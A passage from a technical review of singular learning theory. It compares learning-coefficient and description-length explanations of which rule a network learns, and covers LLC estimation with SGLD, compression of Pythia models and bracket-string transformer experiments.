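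Dependence on implementation is easiest to test by comparing networks that follow the same rule. If some compute it with redundant parts and others with a single delicate mechanism, the redundant networks may have a lower λ, as the voting program in the previous section did. By the free energy formula, training should then favour the redundant networks more strongly as n grows. Rule length gives all these networks the same K, so it predicts no preference. The length of the program each network actually runs, which is close to Carlsmith's "re-writing simplicity", does differ between implementations. But this measure counts redundancy as extra length, so it predicts the opposite preference.

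In Elliott and colleagues' gridworld runs, the LLC estimate drifted down late in training while the agent's policy stayed almost the same. This shows that the estimate depends on how the policy is implemented, but it doesn't show whether training favours one implementation because of its λ.

### What spoils the numbers

The free energy formula leaves out terms that are constant in n, and these can be large. The factor of 58 above is one of them. In the worked example with Δλ = 10 and ΔL = 0.01, a constant of 20 nats against A would move the switch from 9,100 examples to 6,800. With a constant of 60 nats, there would be no switch because B would be ahead at every sample size. Elliott and colleagues also note that changing the prior around two solutions can delay or eliminate a switch.

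Constants cancel when the experimenter compares the odds at two sample sizes. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the odds grow by a factor of 100^Δλ. The log log n term does not cancel completely. If A's multiplicity is one higher than B's, the odds on A gain a factor of ln n, which rises from 6.9 to 11.5 over this range. Ignoring the term would add about 0.1 to the estimate of Δλ. That error hardly matters if the true Δλ is 0.5, but it does if the true value is 0.1.

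A rule's length depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language is arbitrary. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related objection that any predictor corresponds to some description-length function and so can count as having some simplicity bias. Suppose a change of language can lengthen or shorten each rule by up to 20 bits. A ΔK of 50 could then become anything from 10 to 90, and the n* of 3,500 anything from 700 to 6,200. A larger shift could reverse the ranking, as with the maze goals. But no fixed language, however contrived, makes 2^ΔK grow with n, so the signatures are safer evidence than any particular value of the odds or of n*.

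Codes whose precision grows with n are a harder problem because they bring back a log n term. For example, the weight-based code of Urdshals and colleagues tightens its tolerance as n grows, because a fixed tolerance, like the one in Bushnaq's error bound, adds a penalty with every prediction.

The same term can appear in a code made of ordinary programs. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string of data the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, would print it, so short programs count the most. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, construct one fixed program that imitates Bayesian learning for a given statistical model. The program draws random weights a few binary digits at a time. Before it generates the t-th example, it draws enough digits to bring the log probability of that example within 1/t² nats of its value at the exact weights.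 These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.6 nats, however long the data. The code length of the data under the Solomonoff distribution is therefore at most

n L_n + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

where L_n is the best model's average loss on the data and the bounded term includes the cost of describing the model.

This is only an upper limit, and a short exact rule can give a shorter code. Suppose a 50-bit rule predicts the data as well as the best weights do. Stating the rule takes 50 bits, or about 35 nats, for any n. If λ is 4, the λ ln n term alone passes 35 nats at about 5,800 examples, and after that the explicit rule gives the shorter code. So the theorem does not imply that odds based on rule length must grow with n.

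Rule lengths can grow with the amount of data if the rules contain numbers that the learner has to estimate. "Turn left with probability 0.37" is an example, because more data justify more decimal places. Each ordinary parameter of this kind adds about ½ ln n nats. If A has one more such parameter than B, rule length alone makes the odds change with the amount of data, so that change no longer separates the theories. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing rules with no adjustable numbers, such as "the brackets nest correctly".

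## Measuring both quantities on a trained network

The predictions in the previous section need numbers for Δλ and ΔK. Δλ has to come from the weights of trained networks, and ΔK from the two rules and a language for writing them down. Neither number determines the other, as Lau and colleagues show with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input, and f₂ is a long random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0. Near w = 1, the error grows in proportion to the distance from 1, so the squared loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, the error grows as w⁸ and the loss as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. The lookup table takes far more bits to describe than f₁ but is much more degenerate. Lau and colleagues admit that the example feels contrived, since a real network's weights act more like source code than like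 a dial between two ready-made functions.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead move the weights at random near the solution w* and record how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The samples come from a distribution whose density at w is proportional to

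exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

This distribution resembles the posterior but has two added parameters. The inverse temperature β scales the influence of the data, so weights with a high loss remain fairly probable when β is low. The pull strength γ makes weights far from w* improbable, which keeps the samples near the solution under study.

Multiplying the samples' average excess loss by nβ gives λ̂, an estimate of the learning coefficient λ. The volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, while the sampling density falls as exp(−nβε). If the pull toward the trained weights is weak, the samples' excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). For the loss w² and nβ = 100, the average is 0.005, so λ̂ is 1/2. For w⁴ and the same nβ, the average is 0.0025, so λ̂ is 1/4.

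The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training examples.
3. Move the weights by (η/2) × [γ(w* − w) − nβ × gradient], where η is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
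4. Record the loss and return to step 2, for thousands of steps.
5. Discard the early part of the chain, before the loss has levelled off. Lau and colleagues keep only the last 10%.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.
7. Repeat with fresh noise to see how much the estimate varies.

### Settings and signs of failure

Lau and colleagues consider the step size η the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples have not spread out by the end of the chain and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the loss, and the chain may diverge. To check η, they calculate how often an exact version of the sampler, which rejects faulty steps, would have accepted the steps taken. They aim for an average acceptance rate of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower rate means the steps are too large. Their written advice on which way to adjust η is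 reversed.

The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is β = 1/ln n. With 100,000 examples, nβ is then about 8,700, so an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes λ̂ by 8.7. A smaller nβ reduces this noise but lets the samples reach higher losses, perhaps near another solution. Only the product nβ matters, as Elliott and colleagues note for their regret-based version of the estimator.

The pull has a similar trade-off. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a loss that is exactly quadratic. In the notation used here, a direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

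½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. It should contribute 1/2 however small μ is, as long as μ is not zero. With nβ = 100 and μ = 1, it contributes 0.495 if γ is 1, 0.25 if γ is 100 and 0.005 if γ is 10,000. A strong pull therefore hides the gentler directions. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when a chain misbehaves.

There may be no good pull strength for a large model. When Ji and colleagues used a standard pull on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions left the samples with almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict the samples to an explicit region where the predictions are preserved, and change one component of the network at a time.

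Negative estimates are the easiest failure to notice, because λ can't be negative. Either the chain has reached weights with a lower loss than w*, or w* was never a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the second case for a linear loss with gradient g, where the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 100, γ = 10 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −10, even though the loss has no curvature. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can cause this problem because training stops where the penalty balances the loss, and the loss by itself still slopes there.

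Cai uses an estimator from earlier work by Imai that doesn't need the loss at w*. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses also estimates λ. On the pure slope, this estimator gives +10 and the usual one gives −10, so comparing the two can show that a point is not a minimum. However, differences between batches add to the variance. At one stage of training in small networks that classified handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw estimate. Cai removes it by evaluating the same weights on several batches and subtracting the variation among them.

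| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| the loss is still creeping up at the end | the chain is too short or η too small | a longer chain |
| spikes, "not a number", or λ̂ above half the number of weights | η is too large | a smaller η |
| λ̂ is negative | w* is not a minimum, or the chain has left for lower loss | more training, a smaller η, a slightly larger γ |
| repeated chains disagree | the settings don't suit this network | a new search for settings |
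| λ̂ falls steadily as γ rises | the pull hides part of the loss | a smaller γ |
| samples follow a different rule on the test set | the chain has reached another solution | a larger γ or nβ |

### Checks against known answers

An estimate can level off at the wrong value, so the method needs to be tested on networks whose λ is known, such as deep linear networks. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network computes a single matrix product. Many combinations of layers give the same product, which makes the weights highly degenerate, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

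Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks in each class. The estimates closely followed the formula across the whole range. They were also accurate for solutions found by SGD, as they would be in a real experiment. But the formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, and the estimates were made at randomly chosen ones, so the formula was only a lower bound on the values being estimated.

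Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) closed this gap in *From Global to Local* by constructing solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate exactly. They compared five samplers. Plain SGLD could reach the right average, but only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and more often ranked two solutions correctly. It also failed conspicuously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

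Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. An experimenter who used it to compare a typical solution with a highly degenerate one would therefore overestimate Δλ. The estimates might still rank the two solutions correctly, but a prediction such as n^Δλ depends on the size of the gap.

Networks that learn bracket rules are not linear, so success on linear ones is only partly reassuring. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, supply a nonlinear case with a known answer. It is a two-layer network that squares the input to each of its K hidden units. With d inputs and p outputs, and provided that K is not too large, a typical solution has

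λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

For K = 4, d = 10 and p = 5, this gives λ = 28. The network has 60 weights, so without degeneracy λ would be 30. For each of the four hidden units, scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to compensate leaves the output unchanged, which lowers λ by 1/2.

Such networks also help in choosing sampler settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a search for settings that reproduce the known LLC of a deep linear network. But settings that work for one network may fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after a fresh search for settings, and 157 ± 57 with settings fixed in advance for a network with a different activation function. The sampling chains for the second estimate also failed a standard test of agreement.

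### Measuring two solutions on the same terms

The LLC depends on the loss and the training distribution, so estimating it for A on one dataset and for B on another would mix the difference between the solutions with the difference between the datasets. Even two datasets drawn at random from the same distribution can distort the comparison, because nβ magnifies any chance difference in loss. The experimenter should therefore use the same examples for A and B, and for computing the loss at both the sampled weights and the starting point.

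The values of nβ and γ must also be the same for A and B. By Ji and colleagues' formula, a direction with curvature below γ/(nβ) counts at less than half its proper value. If this cutoff differed between A and B, the estimates would count different directions. In their image-classifier experiments, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once and used the same settings for every network in a comparison.

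That policy conflicts with the finding that settings don't always transfer. A reasonable compromise is to require identical data, loss, nβ and γ, which define the quantity being estimated, but let the step size and chain length differ if necessary, provided that both chains level off. Those two settings affect only how well the sampler approximates the quantity. The bias due to step size has no known formula, so the safest evidence is an order that stays the same over a range of step sizes.

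If the network needed extra, distinguishing examples to learn rule B, it may not be at a minimum of the loss on the ambiguous data alone. A little more training on the ambiguous data can fix this, but the experimenter then has to check that the network still follows rule B.

### Four ways to measure description length

The most direct way to obtain ΔK is to write both rules in a small formal language and count the symbols. If the language has 2^b symbols, all encoded at the same length, each symbol is b bits long. This method takes minutes, needs no trained network and gives a number that anybody can check. It is the only one of the four methods that measures rule length as defined earlier. Its weakness is that the choice of language can determine the result.

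A second method is to write a program for each rule and compress its source code with a standard tool such as gzip. The programming language already exists, so the experimenter can't design it to suit the hypothesis. But the result is only an upper limit, because a better programmer might find a shorter program, and general-purpose compressors work poorly on programs of a few dozen characters. The length also depends on the language's built-in commands. In Python, s.count('(')==s.count(')') tests for equal numbers of brackets in 26 characters. Testing for correct nesting takes about 40 characters, using a program that deletes "()" from the string until none is left and then checks that the string is empty. The first test would be longer if Python had no command for counting.

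The third method encodes a whole network. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) list the units, their types and connections, and write each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 gets a short code, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, gets a long one even though it is smaller. Information stored in the later digits of a weight therefore adds to the code length. Their encoding takes 113 bits for a small network that predicts strings of properly nested brackets of one type, and 139 bits for one that predicts a run of a's followed by equally many b's.

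These figures describe particular networks, though, and a rule has many. For nested brackets of two types, Abudy and colleagues began with a perfect network of 579 bits. A search over its weights found another of 490 bits that fitted the data equally well. Ordinary training makes the problem much worse. They trained a 148-bit network for one type of bracket by gradient descent, without any penalty on the weights. Its score on test strings barely changed, but its code grew to 4,876 bits because the weights had acquired long fractions. (They also trained networks to keep the code short, which is a different experiment.)

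The last method is to round or factorize the weights until the loss rises by a fixed amount. It suits large models because it works on networks of any size and doesn't require knowing what rule the network has learned. However, it is probably closely related to λ, given the earlier argument from volume.

### One pair of rules in two languages

Consider two rules for accepting a string of round brackets:

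- Equal: the string has equal numbers of ( and ).
- Nested: the string has equal numbers, and no prefix has more ) than (.

A prefix is any part of the string that begins at its start. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`, but only Equal accepts `)(`.

The first language consists of logical formulas. Let D(x) be the number of ( in x minus the number of ). There are eight symbols, at 3 bits each: D, the whole string s, a prefix p, zero, "=", "≥", "and", and "for every prefix p". Punctuation is free, because if each operation comes before the things it applies to, a reader can reconstruct the grouping. The rules are then

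Equal: D(s) = 0

Nested: D(s) = 0 and, for every prefix p, D(p) ≥ 0

Equal uses 4 symbols (12 bits) and Nested uses 10 (30 bits). The 18-bit gap corresponds to prior odds of about 262,000 to one in favour of Equal.

The second language consists of grammars, which build strings by replacement. Every string starts as the letter S, and a grammar lists what may replace an S. Abudy and colleagues generate their nested strings from a grammar with two options: a bracketed S followed by another S, or nothing. Equal needs a third option, with the brackets the other way round:

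Nested: (S)S | |

Equal: (S)S | )S(S | |

The bar ends an option, and an empty option ends the grammar. This language has four symbols, so each takes 2 bits. Nested is 6 symbols long, or 12 bits, and Equal is 11 symbols long, or 22 bits.

| Language | Equal | Nested | Shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| formulas | 12 bits | 30 bits | Equal, by 18 bits |
| grammars | 22 bits | 12 bits | Nested, by 10 bits |

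Both languages are reasonable choices, since logicians use formulas like the first pair and linguists use grammars like the second. One could argue that formulas suit a network that classifies strings, because they test a given string while grammars generate new ones. Python also puts the two rules in the same order by length as the formulas do. Still, Equal and Nested fail the requirement that their order stay the same in any reasonable language. A supporter of description length could cite the formulas if a network learned Equal, or the grammars if it learned Nested. An experimenter who uses these rules can draw conclusions only about the chosen language, unless the test relies on the signatures described in the previous section.

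### What happened when researchers compressed the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared compressibility with the estimated LLC in the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and snapshots from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each snapshot, they measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a set amount, usually 0.5.

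The clearest results came from quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. Snapshots with a higher LLC needed more values. Over ranges of snapshots that Urdshals and colleagues selected, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits leave out the snapshots that departed from the line. Rounding without adjusting the range of values to keep the loss low gave worse fits.

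Other methods gave weaker or less regular results:

- Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, but in the largest model the relation went flat late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight also did more damage, for the most part, at a higher LLC. Noise of the same size for every weight showed no simple pattern, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.
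- Pruning removed attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, and then retrained the rest. The resulting curves were so irregular that Urdshals and colleagues did not compare them with the LLC.

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities rise during training. The plot of the required number of values against training time looks much like the plot against the LLC, and anything else that rises steadily with training could produce a similar line. A stronger test would compare networks with the same training time and loss but different LLCs.

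The absolute LLC values are also doubtful. Urdshals and colleagues report LLCs in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic for models of this size. They used nβ = 30 because the theoretical temperature gave unstable estimates. By the estimator's definition, a λ̂ of 100 then means that the samples' average loss was 3.3 nats above the trained model's. A language model with that much extra loss has lost most of what it learned, so the estimate describes a much wider region than the neighbourhood of the solution. Their formula for the precision a network needs, (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits for each of d weights, doesn't match the measurements in size either. For a billion weights, an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, and doubling the LLC would make no visible difference. The formula is meant for small tolerances, so this mismatch doesn't refute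 it, but the experiments support only the direction of the relation between LLC and precision.

A separating test can't use compressibility to measure rule length, and the direction of its relationship with λ is enough to show why. If A has the lower λ, its weights will usually survive coarser rounding. An experimenter who took this as a sign of a short description would conclude that both theories favour A, even when the theories actually disagree. For example, a network built on the same principle as the voting program would tolerate more rounding and so count as simpler, although its rule is no shorter.

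Rounding is more useful as a check on the sampler. If A's estimated λ is well below B's, but A breaks at a finer level of rounding, the experimenter should look for a fault in the LLC estimates before using them to test any prediction.

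## Two rules that fit the same training examples: bracket strings

The two bracket rules in the previous section come from the experiment that is closest so far to a direct test of the two theories. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of round brackets. The rules are Equal-Count (Equal in the previous section) and Nested, which adds the condition that no prefix has more ) than (. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so either rule labels them all correctly.

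| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | training |
| `))((` | accept | reject | testing only |

The test set consists of 1,000 strings like the last one, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Li and colleagues score each network by the share of these strings it rejects. They call this OOD accuracy, although the training examples don't determine that rejection is correct. A network that follows Equal-Count scores 0%, and one that follows Nested scores 100%.

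### What 270 transformers learned

The training set had 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half of them acceptable, and each network went through the set five times. The networks had one, two or three layers (about 53,000, 103,000 or 153,000 weights) and two or four attention heads per layer. Weight decay was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks in each of these 18 settings, using five random initialisations and three orderings of the data, for a total of 270. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind. The experiment took only about 25 hours on one modern graphics processor.

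Many of the networks fell into distinct groups. Some scored at or near 0% on the test strings, and a smaller group scored around 90%. Depth made the largest visible difference:

| Layers (90 networks each) | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

None of the one-layer networks learned Nested. Two-layer networks tended towards Nested, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most. Their largest group, 20 networks, scored below 10%, but others came close to following Nested. Only three of the 270 networks followed Nested exactly, rejecting every test string.

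Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers and Nested in networks with two. At the strongest weight decay, all 30 two-layer networks ended up on the Nested side. All 60 one-layer networks trained with any weight decay learned Equal-Count. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Changing only the random initialisation or only the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

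Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted strings that began with ( and rejected those that began with ). They scored about 55% because that is the share of test strings that begin with ). They can't have relied on this shortcut in training, where it would have mislabelled half of the unacceptable strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, an experimenter who sorts networks into two groups should first check that each network follows one of the two rules, because a score of 55% could otherwise be mistaken for a mixture of the two.

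The rules also differ in when they appear. Networks that settled on Equal-Count often did so around the time they mastered the training strings, whereas those that settled on Nested often took much longer. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that Nested is harder to learn fully. But ease of learning isn't the same as rule length or λ, and stopping training early may show only which rule is quicker to find.

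### Does the shorter rule win?

Each rule had the same length in all 270 runs. If we measure length in logical formulas, Equal-Count is 18 bits shorter, so almost every network should have learned it, but two-layer networks mostly leaned towards Nested. Grammars make Nested 10 bits shorter, yet none of the one-layer networks learned it. No other fixed value of ΔK fits these results either, since a single value can't predict both 0 out of 90 and 30 out of 30.

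One-layer networks may be unable to compute Nested, so a supporter of description length can reply that their results don't test the prediction. Some evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, who found attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting condition, but never in a network's first layer. The prediction still fails without the one-layer networks, though, because two- and three-layer networks can both come close to Nested and weight decay pushes them in opposite directions.

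Li and colleagues conclude that "*which* rule is simplest depends on hyperparameters", the settings an experimenter chooses before training. They also tried to use depth, number of heads and weight decay alone to predict which networks would learn Nested. When the predictor compared a Nested network with one other, both new to it, it ranked the Nested one higher 95% of the time. When they withheld every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, this fell to 54%, about the same as guessing. So the settings matter a great deal, but their effects don't carry over simply from one combination to the next.

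These results count against the claim that every network learns the shorter rule. They don't show that networks learn the rule with the lower λ, because the experiment didn't measure λ. But the learning coefficient depends on the architecture, so a preference that changes with depth is unsurprising under that theory. The effect of weight decay is hard to explain under either theory, because weight decay doesn't change the length of either rule. It also doesn't change the lowest λ that each rule can reach, if we compute λ from the loss on the strings alone.

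Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network can move the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?") or the first auxiliary ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). The two rules agree on every training sentence. The 79 networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, but they too split into two groups. So chance can determine which of two rules a network learns, even when everything that either theory measures is the same.

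### How a susceptibility predicts the effect of a string

Wang and Murfet changed the training strings in the same task, which tests the second of the three signatures described earlier, whether the odds depend on the mix of inputs. They used susceptibilities to decide which strings to add. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Here it measures how much the networks near a trained solution change when the training data changes slightly.

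The calculation uses the same random sampling around a solution as the LLC estimate does. For each sampled network, one records its average loss L over the training data and its loss ℓ on a particular string x. The susceptibility of the string is then

χ(x) = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

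*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of this formula. If x made up more of the data, sampled networks that do unusually badly on x would become less probable. If those networks also tend to have a high average loss, making them less probable lowers the average of L, so the susceptibility is negative. If they tend to have a low average loss, the average of L rises and the susceptibility is positive. One set of samples is therefore enough to predict the response to every string in the training set without retraining.

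*Structural Inference* (2025), which brought susceptibilities to neural networks, checked that they provide information beyond the loss. In a small language model, the susceptibility of a word fragment correlated only very weakly with the model's loss on it.

The LLC estimate is nβ times the samples' average excess loss, so Wang and Murfet read a positive susceptibility as a sign that more copies of x would raise the LLC. But the susceptibility formula tracks the old loss L, while an LLC estimate on the new data uses the new loss, to which the extra copies of x contribute directly. Leaving out this contribution can reverse the sign. For example, with a single weight and a quadratic loss, a string whose own loss rises more steeply than the average has a negative susceptibility, but adding it raises the LLC estimate if the sampler pulls towards the trained weights. With many weights, the two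 signs may agree or disagree. The LLCs that Wang and Murfet measured on the new datasets are therefore better evidence than the susceptibilities that led to those datasets.

### Choosing the strings

Wang and Murfet began with 30 of the 270 networks, all with two or three layers, four heads and a weight decay of 0.001. They computed the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings at each network. They then averaged these over the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, to represent Nested, and over the three with the lowest, to represent Equal-Count. The Nested group scored about 91%, so even these networks accepted about one in eleven badly nested strings. The two groups also differ slightly in architecture, because the Nested group includes a two-layer network and the Equal-Count networks all have three layers.

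Two types of string had especially large gaps between the groups:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. They had higher susceptibility at the Nested networks.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, as in `))(())`. In addition, if one counts ( as a step up and ) as a step down, they spend at least as many steps below the starting height as above it. They had higher susceptibility at the Equal-Count networks.

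Wang and Murfet expected that adding almost nested strings to the training set would raise the LLC of Nested, and that adding almost equal strings would raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Both rules reject both types of string, so the training set still fits both rules after either addition.

Their choice involved some judgement. The largest gaps in favour of almost equal strings came from acceptable strings with no obvious pattern, so they used the unacceptable ones, whose gaps were nearly as large. They also wrote programs to generate new strings of each type, instead of reweighting the existing strings exactly as the theory prescribes.

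The Almost Nested dataset replaces 36,600 of the 100,000 unacceptable strings, chosen at random, with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. Almost Equal replaces 67,100 with four copies each of 19,000 strings. By these figures, Almost Equal gained about 9,000 more strings than it lost, so unacceptable strings made up 52% of it instead of half.

These changes are large, whereas the theory of susceptibilities applies to very small ones. About 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, and about 3,700 are almost equal. So almost nested strings went from around 0.5% of the unacceptable strings to 37%, and almost equal strings from around 4% to 71%.

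### What happened to the LLCs and the rules

To see whether the datasets worked as intended, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 of the existing three-layer networks on all three datasets. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, from ten initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

| Dataset | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
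|---|---|---|---|
| original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | fell | fell much more | 0.497 |

On Almost Nested, the LLCs changed as planned and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. On Almost Equal, more of the new networks moved towards Nested, also as planned. Adding the extra strings was expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but it lowered the LLCs of both rules. Nested's LLC fell by more, so the gap still moved in favour of Nested.

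In both cases, the rule whose LLC fell relative to the other's became more common, as the learning-coefficient theory predicts. A theory based on rule length predicts no change, because both rules still fitted every training string and neither changed length. Together with the effect of depth, this is the best evidence so far that rule length in a fixed language doesn't by itself determine which of two rules a network learns.

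However, the experiment tests a change in the gap between the LLCs, not the gap itself. Wang and Murfet describe how the LLCs moved but don't say which rule had the lower one on the original data. For the theory to hold, it would have to be Equal-Count, since most of the new networks learned that rule. Inferring the order of the LLCs from that outcome would be circular, since the order is supposed to predict the outcome.

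The size of the preference is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If we treat the mean score of 0.310 as the share of networks that learned Nested, the odds in favour of Equal-Count are about 2.2 to one. With 200,000 strings, the formula n^Δλ gives these odds if Δλ is about 0.07, which is far smaller than the usual error in an LLC estimate. Increasing the λ of Nested by about 0.3 would raise the odds to 100 to one. So either the two rules happen to have almost the same λ on the original data, or other terms nearly cancel the difference, or training doesn't choose solutions with the odds that the posterior assigns to them. Wang and Murfet assume that training roughly follows those odds, and treat their result as further evidence for that assumption.

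### Did the LLC cause the change?

The LLC and the outcome moved together in two comparisons, which is weak evidence. The Almost Equal result is especially weak because the method predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes, and the percentages above make this plausible. The direct effect of new strings on the loss, which the susceptibility formula omits, could be another reason.

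The sampler settings also make the measured LLCs harder to interpret. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and a pull strength γ of 500, whereas Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when a sampling chain goes wrong. With Wang and Murfet's settings, the formula from Ji and colleagues in the previous section implies that a direction with curvature 1 contributes only 0.083 to the estimate instead of the correct 0.5. If the new strings double its curvature, the contribution rises to 0.143, although the true λ is unchanged. The reported changes may therefore reflect how steeply the loss rises around each solution more than how degenerate the solution is. As noted earlier, steepness can still shift the posterior odds, but not by changing λ.

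Other explanations need neither measure of simplicity. A network can score about 90% on the test strings without computing Nested exactly. It might, for example, reject a string only if the nesting condition fails at several positions. Such a network could wrongly accept almost nested strings, which break the condition only at their last two brackets. In the original data, getting every almost nested string wrong would lower its accuracy by only about 0.25 percentage points, so it would still easily pass the 99% threshold that Li and colleagues set. On Almost Nested, the same mistakes would lower accuracy by about 18 points, so training would remove the approximate rule whatever the λ of exact Nested.

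Far smaller errors could have the same effect. In the free energy formula, a difference in loss of 0.00001 nats per string adds up to 2 nats over 200,000 strings, more than the 0.8 nats that correspond to odds of 2.2 to one. An experimenter should report each existing network's loss on each new dataset, as well as its LLC, to rule this out. If the Nested networks already fit the almost nested strings as well as the Equal-Count networks do, errors are not the explanation.

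For Almost Equal, the new strings may resemble the test strings. Both tend to dip below the starting height and end either at it or two steps away. After training on tens of thousands of such strings labeled "reject", a network that can't count precisely might reject the test strings too. Its OOD accuracy would then rise without any change in its preference between the two exact rules. The small excess of unacceptable strings in this dataset would also make the network more likely to reject the test strings.

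A good control would be a third set of difficult strings that both rules reject but that have about equal susceptibility at the two solutions. If these strings changed the outcome as much, the susceptibility gap would explain little. Wang and colleagues ran a similar control on a much larger model. They reweighted the training data of a reward model, which scores answers to train other models, to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers. Reweighting based on susceptibilities raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favors the wrong answer. A simpler reweighting based only on length overshot the target and lowered performance more on a separate benchmark, so in that case the susceptibilities contained information beyond length.

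But that success also shows that the method doesn't depend on learning coefficients. Wang and colleagues tracked the model's loss on sets of benchmark questions instead of an LLC. They note that their method can be seen as a way to select data by influence, meaning how much each training example affects a chosen result. Someone who doubts that λ matters could accept all of the bracket results and explain them the same way: certain strings influence which rule a network learns, and sampling near trained networks helps to find those strings.

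A susceptibility is an indirect measure even of influence. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that it is an average over sampled weights, not a record of what happens when training continues, so it doesn't show how much the response would vary between continuations. For the bracket networks, the 100 retrained networks per dataset provide part of this information.

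### Are the two rules separate solutions?

The free energy comparison treats Nested and Equal-Count as two regions of weight space, each with its own λ. Some evidence suggests that trained networks don't fit this division neatly. Li and colleagues forced every attention head to attend equally to all preceding symbols. Accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but OOD accuracy often changed considerably. It fell in networks with heads that attend to violations of the nesting condition and rose in networks with another type of head, which also tends to accompany Nested.

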